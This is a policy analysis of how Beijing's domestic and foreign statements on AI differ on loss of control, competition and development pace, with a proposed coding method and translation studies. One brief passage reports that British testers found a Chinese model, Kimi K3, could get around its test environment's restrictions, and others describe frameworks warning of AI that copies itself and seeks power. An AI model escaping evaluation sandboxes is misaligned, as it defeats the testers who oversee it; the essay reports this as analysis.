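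Governments could make the same mistake as the receivers. The Chinese experts who suspect that Americans calling for a slowdown want to contain China may be right. But anyone who considers only what the speaker wants from China will miss anything the speaker loses by saying the same thing to Americans.

### Degrees of restraint

A government can hold back a little or a lot. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) allows for this by letting the speaker's private information be any number from 0 to 1. In AI, the number could be how far a government plans to slow down. The speaker wants each audience's response to equal that number, but an audience may have a bias, meaning that it prefers a response higher or lower than the number by a fixed amount.

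In private, the speaker treats each audience separately. In public, a speaker that cares about both equally behaves as if it were addressing one audience with the average of their biases. Suppose a rival would respond too weakly to news of a slowdown, with a bias of −½, and domestic investors would overreact, with a bias of +½. The speaker would exaggerate the plan to the rival and play it down to investors, so neither would believe a private message. But the average bias is zero, so the speaker can tell both the exact truth in public. If the biases are 0 and ½ instead, the average is ¼, which is too large for any public message to be informative, though the speaker can still tell the unbiased audience everything in private.

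With intermediate biases, a public message can be honest but vague. It might reveal only whether a government plans to slow down a lot or a little. An observer who expects an exact commitment could therefore miss an honest signal.

Goltsman and Pavlov also show that combining public and private messages can be better than using either alone. In their example, with biases of 0 and ¼, the speaker publicly announces whether the number is above about 0.73. If it is, the speaker privately tells the unbiased audience the exact number. The announcement keeps the speaker from telling each audience a different lie. A joint statement followed by private talks between experts might work similarly.

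All these models assume that the speaker can't prove its claims. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that when a speaker can certify its statements, mutual discipline disappears, and the speaker may reveal the whole truth in private but not in public. A speaker that can show a rival its chip records doesn't need an angry home audience to make its claim of restraint believable.

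### Do the audiences hear each other?

The model needs only one message that both audiences hear. If Washington reads what Beijing tells its own officials, that home message is effectively public, even if the officials never learn what Beijing says abroad. Washington can then rely on the home message and ignore private assurances, so a matching foreign statement gives it no new information.

This matters for China, where foreigners can probably learn what citizens are told more easily than citizens can learn what Beijing tells foreigners. *External Propaganda*, Lyhne-Gold's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, describes a long-standing Communist Party principle of distinguishing between audiences inside and outside the country. Keeping the two separate was fairly simple when domestic broadcasts stayed at home and foreign-language magazines went abroad. The internet has weakened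 the separation, but the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, helps preserve it.

Prominent American and Chinese texts now reach the other country quickly. On 8 September, the news site Axios reported warnings from three researchers at the American AI company Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity. A Chinese site carried the *Global Times* version on 10 September, and Cowhig (2026) translated it into English the next day in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. In November, China's foreign ministry criticised a new American rule on chip exports one day after the Commerce Department issued it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). These cases show that each side follows the other's news and regulations, but not that foreigners can read internal speeches or instructions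 to provincial officials, which would reveal more about what a government plans to do.

Foreign readers can also change what a government lets people say at home. In 2022, volunteers in the Great Translation Movement translated nationalist Chinese posts about the war in Ukraine. The Diplomat (2022) reported that, after a backlash abroad, China began censoring sexist posts that mocked Ukrainian civilians. The state-run Global Times accused the movement of spreading extreme content. If Beijing treats AI messaging the same way, it may make its public texts more cautious and issue its real instructions where foreigners can't read them.

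Hearing every word may not be enough either. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) shows that two people with shared interests can sometimes reach a decision in front of a suspicious observer without giving them grounds to object. In one example, two managers discuss a mine that the public would oppose unless it was at least as likely to be good as mediocre. One manager knows the benefits and the other the environmental harm. They reveal just enough to rule out a bad project, and the public can't tell whether an approved project is good or only mediocre. A ministry and an AI company could discuss a training run in much the same way.

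Translation can mislead readers even when nobody is hiding anything. In November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* published an essay on AI risk, and within a week English-speaking readers were discussing it. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the essay's term *zhineng baofa* can mean "intelligence explosion", but that some Chinese readers read it as the looser "intelligence burst". To many AI researchers, an intelligence explosion means AI systems rapidly improving themselves beyond human control. An American analyst who reads the essay that way may think Beijing has given its officials a much more specific warning than the one they understood.

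## Comparing texts fairly

A fair comparison of a government's domestic and international statements about AI needs rules that the analyst fixes before reading the texts, so that someone else following them would get about the same result. Governments publish so many statements about AI that anyone who wants to show a difference can usually find one, for example by setting an angry newspaper column for domestic readers beside a polite speech to a summit.

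### A procedure for two analysts

Content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories and count them, supplies most of the tools. Two analysts could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a period and a list of channels, and collect every text about AI from those channels.
2. Label each text by its intended audience: home, foreign or both.
3. Pair each foreign text with the home text closest to it in date by the same speaker or, failing that, by a speaker of the same rank. Drop pairs more than 60 days apart, and report how many texts have no partner.
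4. Code every text separately, in its original language, without looking at the other analyst's codes.
5. Compare the codes, publish the disagreements, and only then count matches and gaps.
6. Repeat the exercise for another subject, such as trade, to learn how often this government's home and foreign messages differ anyway.

A fair comparison accounts for each text's date and speaker, since a government can change its position or be replaced. A gap between a Biden official's speech abroad and a Trump order at home might reflect only an election. The speaker's rank also matters because a junior diplomat may have no authority to promise anything.

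Zhang and Shaw's *Xi–Biden Summit coverage* compares how two national newspapers that reflect party policy covered the same summit in November 2023. *People's Daily* publishes in Chinese, mainly for readers at home, and *China Daily* publishes in English for readers abroad. The pairing is good because the event and the type of publication are the same, so differences in coverage probably have something to do with the audience.

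The 60-day limit is arbitrary, but a much shorter one could mislead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hearing on "China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy"* (2011), testimony to a US commission, described new Chinese territorial claims that tended to appear first in channels for foreigners and later in domestic media. An analyst who compared only texts from the same week would have found a gap that later closed.

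### Three themes

A government can express worry about AI, a desire to compete and a sense of urgency in the same speech, so analysts should code these three themes separately. They can score two of them from 0 to 2.

| Theme | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No mention | Names the danger that AI escapes human direction | Commits the government to a specific measure against it |
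| Competition between states | No mention | Mentions rivals or a race | Makes getting or staying ahead a goal |

The third theme, the pace of development, works better with labels: "faster", "slower", "slower if others do" or "silent". A text supports restraint in development only if it has one of the two "slower" labels. A score of 2 for loss of control isn't enough, since the measure might be a research grant. If the measure is a limit on use, such as keeping humans in charge of weapons, the analysts should record the limit and check whether the other text also contains it.

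Chinese vocabulary makes the first theme harder to code. In DigiChina's *Forum* on a July 2026 speech by Xi, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that *kekong*, "controllable", has long been common in Chinese AI policy. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks that *shikong*, "loss of control", probably refers to misbehaving AI systems. So *shikong* should normally score at least 1, while *kekong* should score only if the context makes the danger clear.

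The word *anquan* causes similar trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard that requires AI developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", with the political security of the regime at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. These rules place a real burden on companies, but much of it concerns what chatbots may say about politics. If Beijing promised *anquan* to its own officials and "AI safety" to a summit, the two texts could appear to match while requiring quite different things.

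### A coding example

Suppose a science minister addresses the national legislature on 3 March and an international summit on 20 March. The sentences here are invented.

| Audience | Text | Loss of control | Competition | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | "We will overtake every other country in AI and approve new data centres in half the time. Our scientists must not let these systems escape human control." | 1 | 2 | Faster |
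| Foreign | "AI could escape human control, and no country can prevent this alone. We would limit our largest training runs if others limited theirs." | 1 | 0 | Slower if others do |

An analyst with a single category called "safety" would report a match, because both texts warn about human control. The separate codes show that the minister offered restraint only abroad, but they don't show why.

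Analysts will disagree about some texts, and a simple percentage can make their agreement look better than it is. Say they read 40 texts and decide whether each one mentions pace at all. Each analyst finds 30 texts silent, and they agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. But if they had handed out the same labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

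(0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6

Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. These two analysts should probably sharpen their definitions before they count any gaps.

Using an AI model to code the texts could introduce its own gap between the home and foreign results. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials of models that handle both images and text. The models framed their answers in line with Chinese state positions in 16% of responses to Chinese prompts and 6% of responses to English ones. Every model shifted in this direction, and the size of the shift depended little on where the model came from. Coding texts is a different task from answering questions, but instructing a model in Chinese for the home texts and in English for the foreign ones still seems risky.

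### Which channels speak for the government

A text's rank indicates how far it speaks for the government as a whole. A reasonable order for the two countries would be:

| Rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central Committee documents | Executive orders and national strategies |
| 2 | Xi's speeches | Presidential speeches and posts |
| 3 | *People's Daily* and the party journal *Qiushi* | Cabinet interviews |
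| 4 | Ministry texts | |
| 5 | *Global Times* | |

The rows do not line up across the two countries. A cabinet interview is not the American equivalent of a *People's Daily* editorial.

Godwin and Miller, in *China Strategic Perspectives*, a series from the US National Defense University, give the most detailed ranking of Chinese statements by authority. Leaders' statements range from those of provincial party chiefs up to those of the general secretary. Official protests range from remarks at a foreign ministry briefing up to a statement in the name of the government. In *People's Daily*, editorials rank above "commentator articles", while ordinary reporting and signed articles do not represent the leadership's position. An analyst therefore has to record the type of article as well as the newspaper. Similarly, the November 2026 essay on AI risk in *Qiushi* should not automatically count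 as an instruction to officials.

The ladders are parallel, so they don't settle whether an editorial outranks a ministry statement. *People's Daily* is the Central Committee's official newspaper, which is a good reason to rank its editorials higher. But a ministry, unlike a newspaper, can issue rules that companies have to obey. Since the harm from misleading one's own officials comes from giving them instructions, the analysts should record whether a text contains instructions, separately from its rank.

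Godwin and Miller developed their ranking to detect warnings of war. In 1978, local Chinese officials made the first protests in a border dispute with Vietnam. The foreign ministry and *People's Daily* took over as the dispute got worse, and the government issued a statement when China invaded in February 1979. The rank of the source rose with the seriousness of the dispute in this case, although Godwin and Miller chose it as a classic example. Beijing may not move a promise of restraint up through the same ranks.

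Treating a tabloid's opinions as government policy is a common error. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a *Guardian* headline reporting that "state media" wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in *Global Times*, which *People's Daily* owns. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China who co-wrote the ranking, considers nothing in *Global Times* authoritative because it is a commercial paper that doesn't represent its parent.

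Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early commentary of the kind *Global Times* publishes is a sign of domestic pressure that the government is tolerating, and shows roughly how far debate is allowed to go. *The Great Narrative Game* (Krivokhizh and Soboleva, 2025) cites the view that the newspaper's provocative articles also let Beijing collect foreign reactions. Experts' claims in *Global Times* that Americans want to contain China through AI safety are therefore evidence of what Beijing lets experts say, but weak evidence of what Xi believes.

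The ranking of American sources has less research behind it. Godwin and Miller mention only that Washington has a similar hierarchy of warnings, from State Department spokespeople up to the president. Executive orders and strategies rank first because they tell agencies what to do. A president's post outranks a cabinet secretary's interview, but it may contain no instructions, and the president can contradict it the next day. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement would rank below anything Trump signed or wrote about it.

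Congress does not fit on this ladder, because its members don't speak for the president. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives frequently appealed to competition between countries. The study is good evidence of what American legislators heard, but coding a company's testimony as the government's home message would be a mistake.

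### Inside and outside

The Chinese principle of distinguishing between domestic and foreign audiences is called *neiwai youbie*, roughly "insiders and outsiders are different". Recorded Future (2022), drawing on the work of the political scientist Anne-Marie Brady, explains that for many years from the 1980s the party mainly used the Propaganda Department for messages to Chinese citizens and the Office for External Propaganda, better known as the State Council Information Office, for messages to foreigners.

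The party has since divided the foreign audience further. In *1 Key for 1 Lock*, Thorne (2022) traces "precise communication", which borrows from how advertisers divide up a market. In 2021 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should fit its message to different regions, countries and groups. The title comes from Chinese scholars who compared each audience to a lock that needs its own key.

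When Chinese texts differ by audience, it may only mean that propaganda officials adapted the message to each audience, as their job requires. Telling farmers that AI will improve harvests and African diplomats that it will train engineers is ordinary tailoring, not a gap, because neither message concerns restraint.

The outlet does not always reveal the audience, either. The Lowy Institute found that *People's Daily* commentaries in 2025 under the pen name Zhong Sheng cited American history and American critics of tariffs, apparently to influence debate in the United States. Arcesati points out in the DigiChina forum that Xi's speech in July 2026 addressed the nation and the world together. Analysts should label texts like these "both" and exclude them from the pairs, because otherwise a speech could be matched with itself.

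Tailoring is normal, so a study of AI messages needs a baseline from other subjects to show whether its gaps are unusual. The testimony published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives two older examples. After China destroyed a satellite in a test in January 2007, officials told foreigners that poor coordination between ministries had caused the government's long silence, but domestic media did not carry this explanation. In January 2011 Hu Jintao, then China's president, told the US defence secretary that a test flight of a new fighter jet had taken place without his knowledge. Domestic news media did not cover that remark, apart from sceptical coverage on one web portal.

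The testimony does not count the occasions when China told both audiences the same thing, so it can't show how often the messages differed. If an analyst found a gap in 12 of 20 pairs of texts on trade and in 13 of 20 on AI, the AI gaps would probably be routine. If only 3 of the trade pairs had a gap, the AI result would need an explanation.

### What translation adds and removes

The official English version of a speech to Chinese officials is a foreign message, because the government prepared it for outsiders. Sabine Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* summarises a 2022 study of how much these versions differ from the originals. Mokry selected passages on the government's world view, its foreign policy goals and its means from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019, compared them with the official English translations, and sorted the differences into three types.

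| Type | Chinese original, in Mokry's translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: the meaning stays the same | "international situation" | "world" |
| Degree: the meaning is similar but stronger or weaker | "push forward the establishment of a community" | "build a community" |
| Substantive: the meaning changes | the UN is at the core of the "current global governance system" | the UN is at the core of the "global governance system" |

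The word "current" matters in the last row because it hints that the system could change.

More than half of the documents contained some difference, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91% of the differences of substance and 68% of the differences of degree changed the intentions China signalled. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambitions that conflict with existing international norms. In the report to the 2017 party congress, for example, the Chinese text describes an intention to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while the English describes China as having encouraged its evolution.

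The number of differences varied widely by type of document. Party congress reports, which Mokry calls the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system, averaged three differences of degree each, while Xi's domestic speeches had none. An analyst who relied on English versions would miss these differences in some of the texts that deserve the most weight.

If AI documents follow the same pattern, their English versions will make Beijing look more accommodating than the Chinese ones do. Reading everything in English could then hide a gap between domestic and international messaging, because the analyst would only be comparing messages meant for foreigners. But Mokry studied foreign policy statements, and the sample ends in 2019, before most of the current argument about AI. The finding that carries over best is that a Chinese text and its official translation differ meaningfully about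 half the time, so one such difference in an AI document is not unusual.

Not every difference is deliberate. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, warns that the foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and often paraphrase what officials said. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of Mokry's results. Minor differences fell from about two per document in 2013 to almost none by 2019, as one would expect if the translators were getting more careful. Substantive differences, however, rose sharply in 2019. Mokry leaves the motives open and has published the data as *Replication Data for: What is lost in translation?*, so other researchers can check how the differences were sorted.

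Machine translation is an inexpensive way to check for differences between the Chinese and English texts. When Mokry ran the Chinese texts through two programs, both caught every difference of degree. Google Translate caught 94.7% of the substantive differences and DeepL caught 97.4%. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 38 substantive differences, so the findings about them rest on fairly few passages. Both programs missed a case in which the Chinese text called China a great power and the English called it only a country.

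Translators outside the government can create gaps too. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* describes a study arguing that foreigners read a speech by Xi as too warlike, when he was referring to ideological tensions and not armed conflict. The choice of which texts to translate may matter even more. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examined 335 Chinese texts and their English versions in an archive run by an American think tank, and concluded that selection shapes the archive's picture of China more than wording does. An analyst who collects only texts already translated into English is relying on the translators' selection.

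### What researchers have measured

*Converging Discourse, Diverging Audiences*, a master's thesis (Jiang, 2025), compares three Chinese sources from 2007 to 2022. The state broadcaster CCTV addresses the general public, *People's Daily* addresses party members and politically engaged citizens, and Government Work Reports address officials. For each year and each of a set of keywords, a program listed the 100 words that each source used in contexts most similar to the keyword's. Jiang then scored how far the lists overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists, giving some weight to the order of the words.

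| Subject | *People's Daily* and work reports | *People's Daily* and CCTV | Work reports and CCTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 0.084 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Political | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.055 |
| Societal | 0.108 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

All of these scores are low. Without the weights, two 100-word lists that shared 15 words would score 15/185, or about 0.08. On economic and societal subjects, the two sources for better-informed readers resembled each other most, as Jiang had predicted, but on political subjects *People's Daily* was closer to CCTV. One of Jiang's explanations is that work reports are technical documents with no role in political mobilisation.

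That explanation is a reason not to compare unlike genres. If a work report and a newspaper differ this much when both address people inside China, an analyst who compares a Chinese industrial plan with a UN speech will find large differences that have little to do with whether the audience is foreign. American texts probably have the same problem, since an executive order and a summit toast would differ even if the president meant the same thing by both.

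Jiang also found that the three sources became more alike in the crises of 2009 and 2020, so a match during an emergency may reflect tighter control of the media more than a settled policy. The thesis includes no foreign texts and nothing on AI, and its keywords all came from *People's Daily* articles of the Xi era. Overlapping vocabulary is also a poor guide to commitments, since "we will slow down" and "we will not slow down" share nearly all their words.

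*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Łódź, examines China's foreign messages on AI using 794 Chinese-language texts from its mission to the UN, dating from 2024 and 2025. AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 coded segments, or 3.8%. It shared a segment with another theme 412 times. Development made up 40% of these overlaps, governance 29% and security 13%. Hegemony and the West made up seven overlaps, or under 2%, and including references to the United States raised the count only to eight.

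This suggests that Chinese diplomats at the UN rarely present AI as a contest with a rival. But counts can miss important sentences, and the brief quotes one speech that warns against using AI to maintain hegemony. The coding scheme has no category for loss of control or for the pace of development, so it can't show whether China offered restraint. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that China keeps its principles vague and leaves out surveillance and enforcement, which leaves it free to act at home. Testing that argument would require coding Chinese domestic texts in the same way.

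In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. Of these, 85% took no position on the essay they discussed. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site translated nearly all of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

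This coverage plays down the race and takes the danger seriously, but it isn't clearly a government message to the Chinese public. Most of the outlets were technology and finance sites or accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and the state-affiliated coverage came from one news outlet and one think tank. Duff thinks editors made most of the cuts without being told to. The study is good evidence that warnings about AI circulate freely among Chinese readers, but very little evidence of what the government tells its officials.

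No published study seems to pair a government's domestic and international texts on AI and code both for restraint. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) comes fairly close for China, examining its domestic and international AI policy together and arguing that its behaviour abroad makes sense only in relation to its ambitions at home. However, it interprets policy rather than counting matched texts.

Texts to count are getting easier to find. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) released 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Its case studies of Russia and Ukraine found that outlets for foreign readers favoured disputed international stories over domestic affairs, so researchers would need to match articles by event before comparing their coverage of AI. They would also have to add speeches, orders and party documents, since news articles rank low on both countries' ladders.

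## What Beijing says about AI in Chinese and abroad

The main Chinese texts on AI are few enough to compare by hand. They mostly support the hypothesis that Beijing's messages at home and abroad differ a little on loss of control, differ more on competition, and don't differ on the pace of development, because Beijing has not promised either audience that it will slow down. On loss of control, though, the home message is more detailed.

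### The two records

The foreign record consists mostly of speeches and declarations. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of them in English. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It chose the statements to show that China wants to coordinate, so the memo is a better guide to what Chinese officials have offered than to how often they complain about the United States.

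In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, spoke to the Security Council about AI. That October the foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang raised the subject at Davos in January 2025, and in July 2025 the ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. A year later Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

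The domestic record starts earlier, in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials in a development plan to build a first-mover advantage in AI and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders. That August the State Council issued a plan called "AI+", which Cowhig describes as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has overseen a series of AI safety frameworks since September 2024. An article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, and the essay on AI risk in *Qiushi* appeared in late 2026.

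Few of these texts closely match one aimed at the other audience. Ding's speech and Xi's study session had different speakers and were three months apart. Xi's speech in Shanghai is excluded because it addressed both audiences. The best pair is the Action Plan of July 2025 and the "AI+" plan of August 2025, since both are official policy documents issued about a month apart. Looser comparisons can still show what Beijing tells each audience, but not how often the messages differ.

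### Loss of control

Chinese diplomats have warned foreigners about losing control of AI since at least 2023. Zhang told the Security Council that the world should keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", prevent risks beyond human control, and keep the ability to press a stop button. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of human extinction in a briefing to the Council, but was there as a scientist and did not speak for the government. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control, and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

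The regulator's domestic documents describe the danger more precisely. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governance principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

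In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

On loss of control, most of Beijing's statements to foreign audiences score 1 out of 2 because they only name the danger. The domestic agent guidelines score 2, slightly higher, which is the opposite of what a suspicious observer would expect. If Beijing had invented the concern for foreigners, it would have had little reason to write the most detailed version for Chinese engineers.

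The guidelines also come closest to matching Beijing's domestic and international messages on restraint, since the "human control" it calls for abroad is roughly the same limit as the final say the guidelines give users at home. But this limit applies to how AI is used, so a company that has to let users approve an agent's decisions loses some speed and convenience but can still train as large a model as it likes.

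The frameworks are weaker evidence than the guidelines. They are not legally binding. The standards committee that drafted the first framework presented it as a way to carry out the 2023 Initiative and published it in both Chinese and English, so it was partly meant for foreign readers from the start.

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, does not always refer to an AI system escaping human direction. In *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦*, a commentary in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Li Zhengwei (2026) warned of "extreme" *shikong* risks from agents with high-level access to computers, but was describing the danger that criminals might misuse such agents to break into systems. The May guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the phrase may cover ordinary malfunctions too. Giving every use of *shikong* a score of 1 would therefore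 overstate how much Beijing tells its own people about rogue AI.

Chen's article, which appeared in the regulator's own journal on 13 September 2026, emphasised other dangers. Jinrongjie's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal, summarises the six risks on his list:

| Risk | Chen's main example |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use AI to mass-produce political rumours |
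| Cyberattacks | New American models find and exploit software flaws |
| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users feed sensitive data to foreign AI products |
| Unequal development | Some countries restrict access to advanced technology |
| Social governance | Law and ethics lag behind automated decisions |
| Warfare | AI moves from a supporting role to a key role in combat |

AI that escapes human control is not one of the six. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but he was worried about people using such models against Chinese infrastructure. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had done so.

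Beijing has more than one domestic message on AI risk. The internet regulator warns about machines that seek power, while the head of state security puts threats to the party first. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve party control. If so, Chinese security officials may sincerely want AI to be "always under human control" but mean something narrower by it than delegates at a summit do.

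English-language coverage can hide this difference. Three days after Chen's article appeared, China Daily reported it to readers abroad under the headline *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The headline would fit Xi's Shanghai speech equally well, and a foreign reader who read only the headline could easily conclude that Chen's article and the speech match on AI safety.

Two translations of the Shanghai speech show the same problem on a smaller scale. In the official English, which MIRI quotes, Xi wants to strengthen "the line of security". In *China's Mythos Moment*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the same passage is about reinforcing "the safety baseline". "Security" and "safety" are both fair translations of *anquan*, but "security" suggests policing, while "safety" suggests precautions taken by AI laboratories.

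### Competition

At home, Chinese leaders treat strength in AI as a national goal. The 2017 plan set a date for China to lead the world in AI. At the study session in April 2025, Xi admitted that China had gaps to close and called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Chen told officials to recognise the risks of AI but also to seize the initiative. He wrote that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will control the battlefield. The plan and Chen's article would both score 2 for competition. The study session is borderline because Xi spoke of catching up, which isn't quite the same as getting ahead.

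Abroad, officials tend to present competition as others' mistake. Ding warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everybody ignores. An English-language article on China-US Focus argued that China does not see itself as a strategic competitor in AI, and described it as a defender of global AI security. This is consistent with the count of Chinese texts at the UN, in which AI rarely appeared beside references to hegemony, the West or the United States.

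The contrast is less sharp than these examples suggest, because the home audience hears the peaceful version too. Three days before Xi spoke in Shanghai, Huan Yu Ping (2026) told Chinese readers in a *People's Daily* commentary that the world could share the benefits of AI only by giving up narrow zero-sum thinking. In the same week, Zhang Xiaoru (2026) criticised a few rich countries for building technical barriers to protect their monopoly, in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a Chinese-language survey for Xinhua. Zhang also reported that weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, had overtaken use of American ones. Zhang presented this as evidence that China was helping poorer countries, but a reader could just as well take it as a sign that China was ahead in a race with the United States.

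Beijing therefore tells both audiences that rivalry is bad and that the United States causes it, but its diplomats leave out China's own wish to lead when they speak abroad. On the coding scheme, domestic statements reach 2, while foreign statements mostly stay at 0 or 1. Some of this gap is ordinary tailoring, since diplomats rarely announce at the UN that their country plans to win. The gap still bears on restraint more directly than the statements about human control do, because a government that has told its officials to get ahead will find it harder to accept a competitive disadvantage later, however sincerely its diplomats dislike the race.

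The result also depends on which channel an analyst uses for the foreign message. *Global Times* publishes in English and often attacks American AI policy by name, so an analyst who used it would find plenty of competitive language and might report no gap between the domestic and foreign messages. An analyst who used speeches at the UN would find a wide gap. The speeches are the better choice because *Global Times* isn't authoritative.

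### Pace

Two documents from 2025 show how little Beijing says about slowing AI development, either at home or abroad. The "AI+" plan told officials to raise the use of new AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets cover adoption, not development, but a government that wants AI used so widely so soon is unlikely to want developers to pause. The Action Plan, published a month earlier, renewed Beijing's call for a widely recognised AI safety framework but did not promise to limit training.

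On pace, the first document is labeled "faster" and the second "silent". Neither supports restraint in development, so the difference isn't the kind of gap that matters for the test. China's position on pace belongs in the row for governments that are consistent without a match.

Later domestic texts take the same approach. Weilaiwang's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, notes that the new five-year plan calls for deepening and expanding "AI+", and describes a new article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, that addresses AI safety and development together. The plan and the law are among the most binding texts in the domestic record, while the most alarming descriptions of loss of control come from texts that bind officials much less.

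One English text, the February China Daily commentary *Superintelligence development* (2026), does conclude that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster. It assigns the greater responsibility to countries with advanced AI. A newspaper commentary is not an offer from Beijing, so this one does not establish that Beijing urges restraint abroad but not at home.

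Chinese companies do not seem to expect a slowdown. jacquesthibs says the heads of Chinese laboratories talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". ChinaTalk noted in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had released its powerful Kimi K3 model apparently without close government scrutiny. In August, according to the Straits Times article, British testers found that K3 could get around their test environment's restrictions.

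ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators might restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Ten days later, in Shanghai, Xi praised openness. If the regulators go ahead, what China does at home will differ from what it promises foreigners. But the difference will be about sharing models, and China does not slow the AI race by keeping a model for itself.

### September 2026

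Beijing's views on human control and on slowing down nearly conflicted within one week. On 12 September Amodei proposed in an essay that American companies and their government slow the development of the most advanced AI. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that he accused of copying American models. Two days later *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. The editorial argued that shutting China out of global AI development would itself increase the risk of loss of control.

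A longer news report, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. It quoted Amodei's hope that the measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to say that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. In 2025 Xiao had argued for building trust between the two countries to deal with the existential risks of AI, so hostility to Amodei's plan doesn't imply indifference to those risks.

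Meanwhile, other Chinese institutions were promoting AI safety. Chen's article came out the day after Amodei's. On 14 September China opened its annual cybersecurity week, where officials released a third version of the safety framework. Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments that month to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

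Beijing can want humans to control AI and also refuse a plan that would leave China further behind. A government that wanted restraint and one that wanted to race would both reject Amodei's package, so an observer can learn very little from the rejection about which kind Beijing is. An observer would learn much more from Beijing's answer to a proposal for equal limits with no new chip controls.

On 10 September *Global Times* had covered the Anthropic researchers' warning, which included no such demands. In the opening that Cowhig translated, the newspaper reported the warning without attacking anyone's motives and noted that the researchers did not think the threat was imminent. It treated two warnings from the same company very differently within four days, which suggests that it objected to the plans for China rather than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

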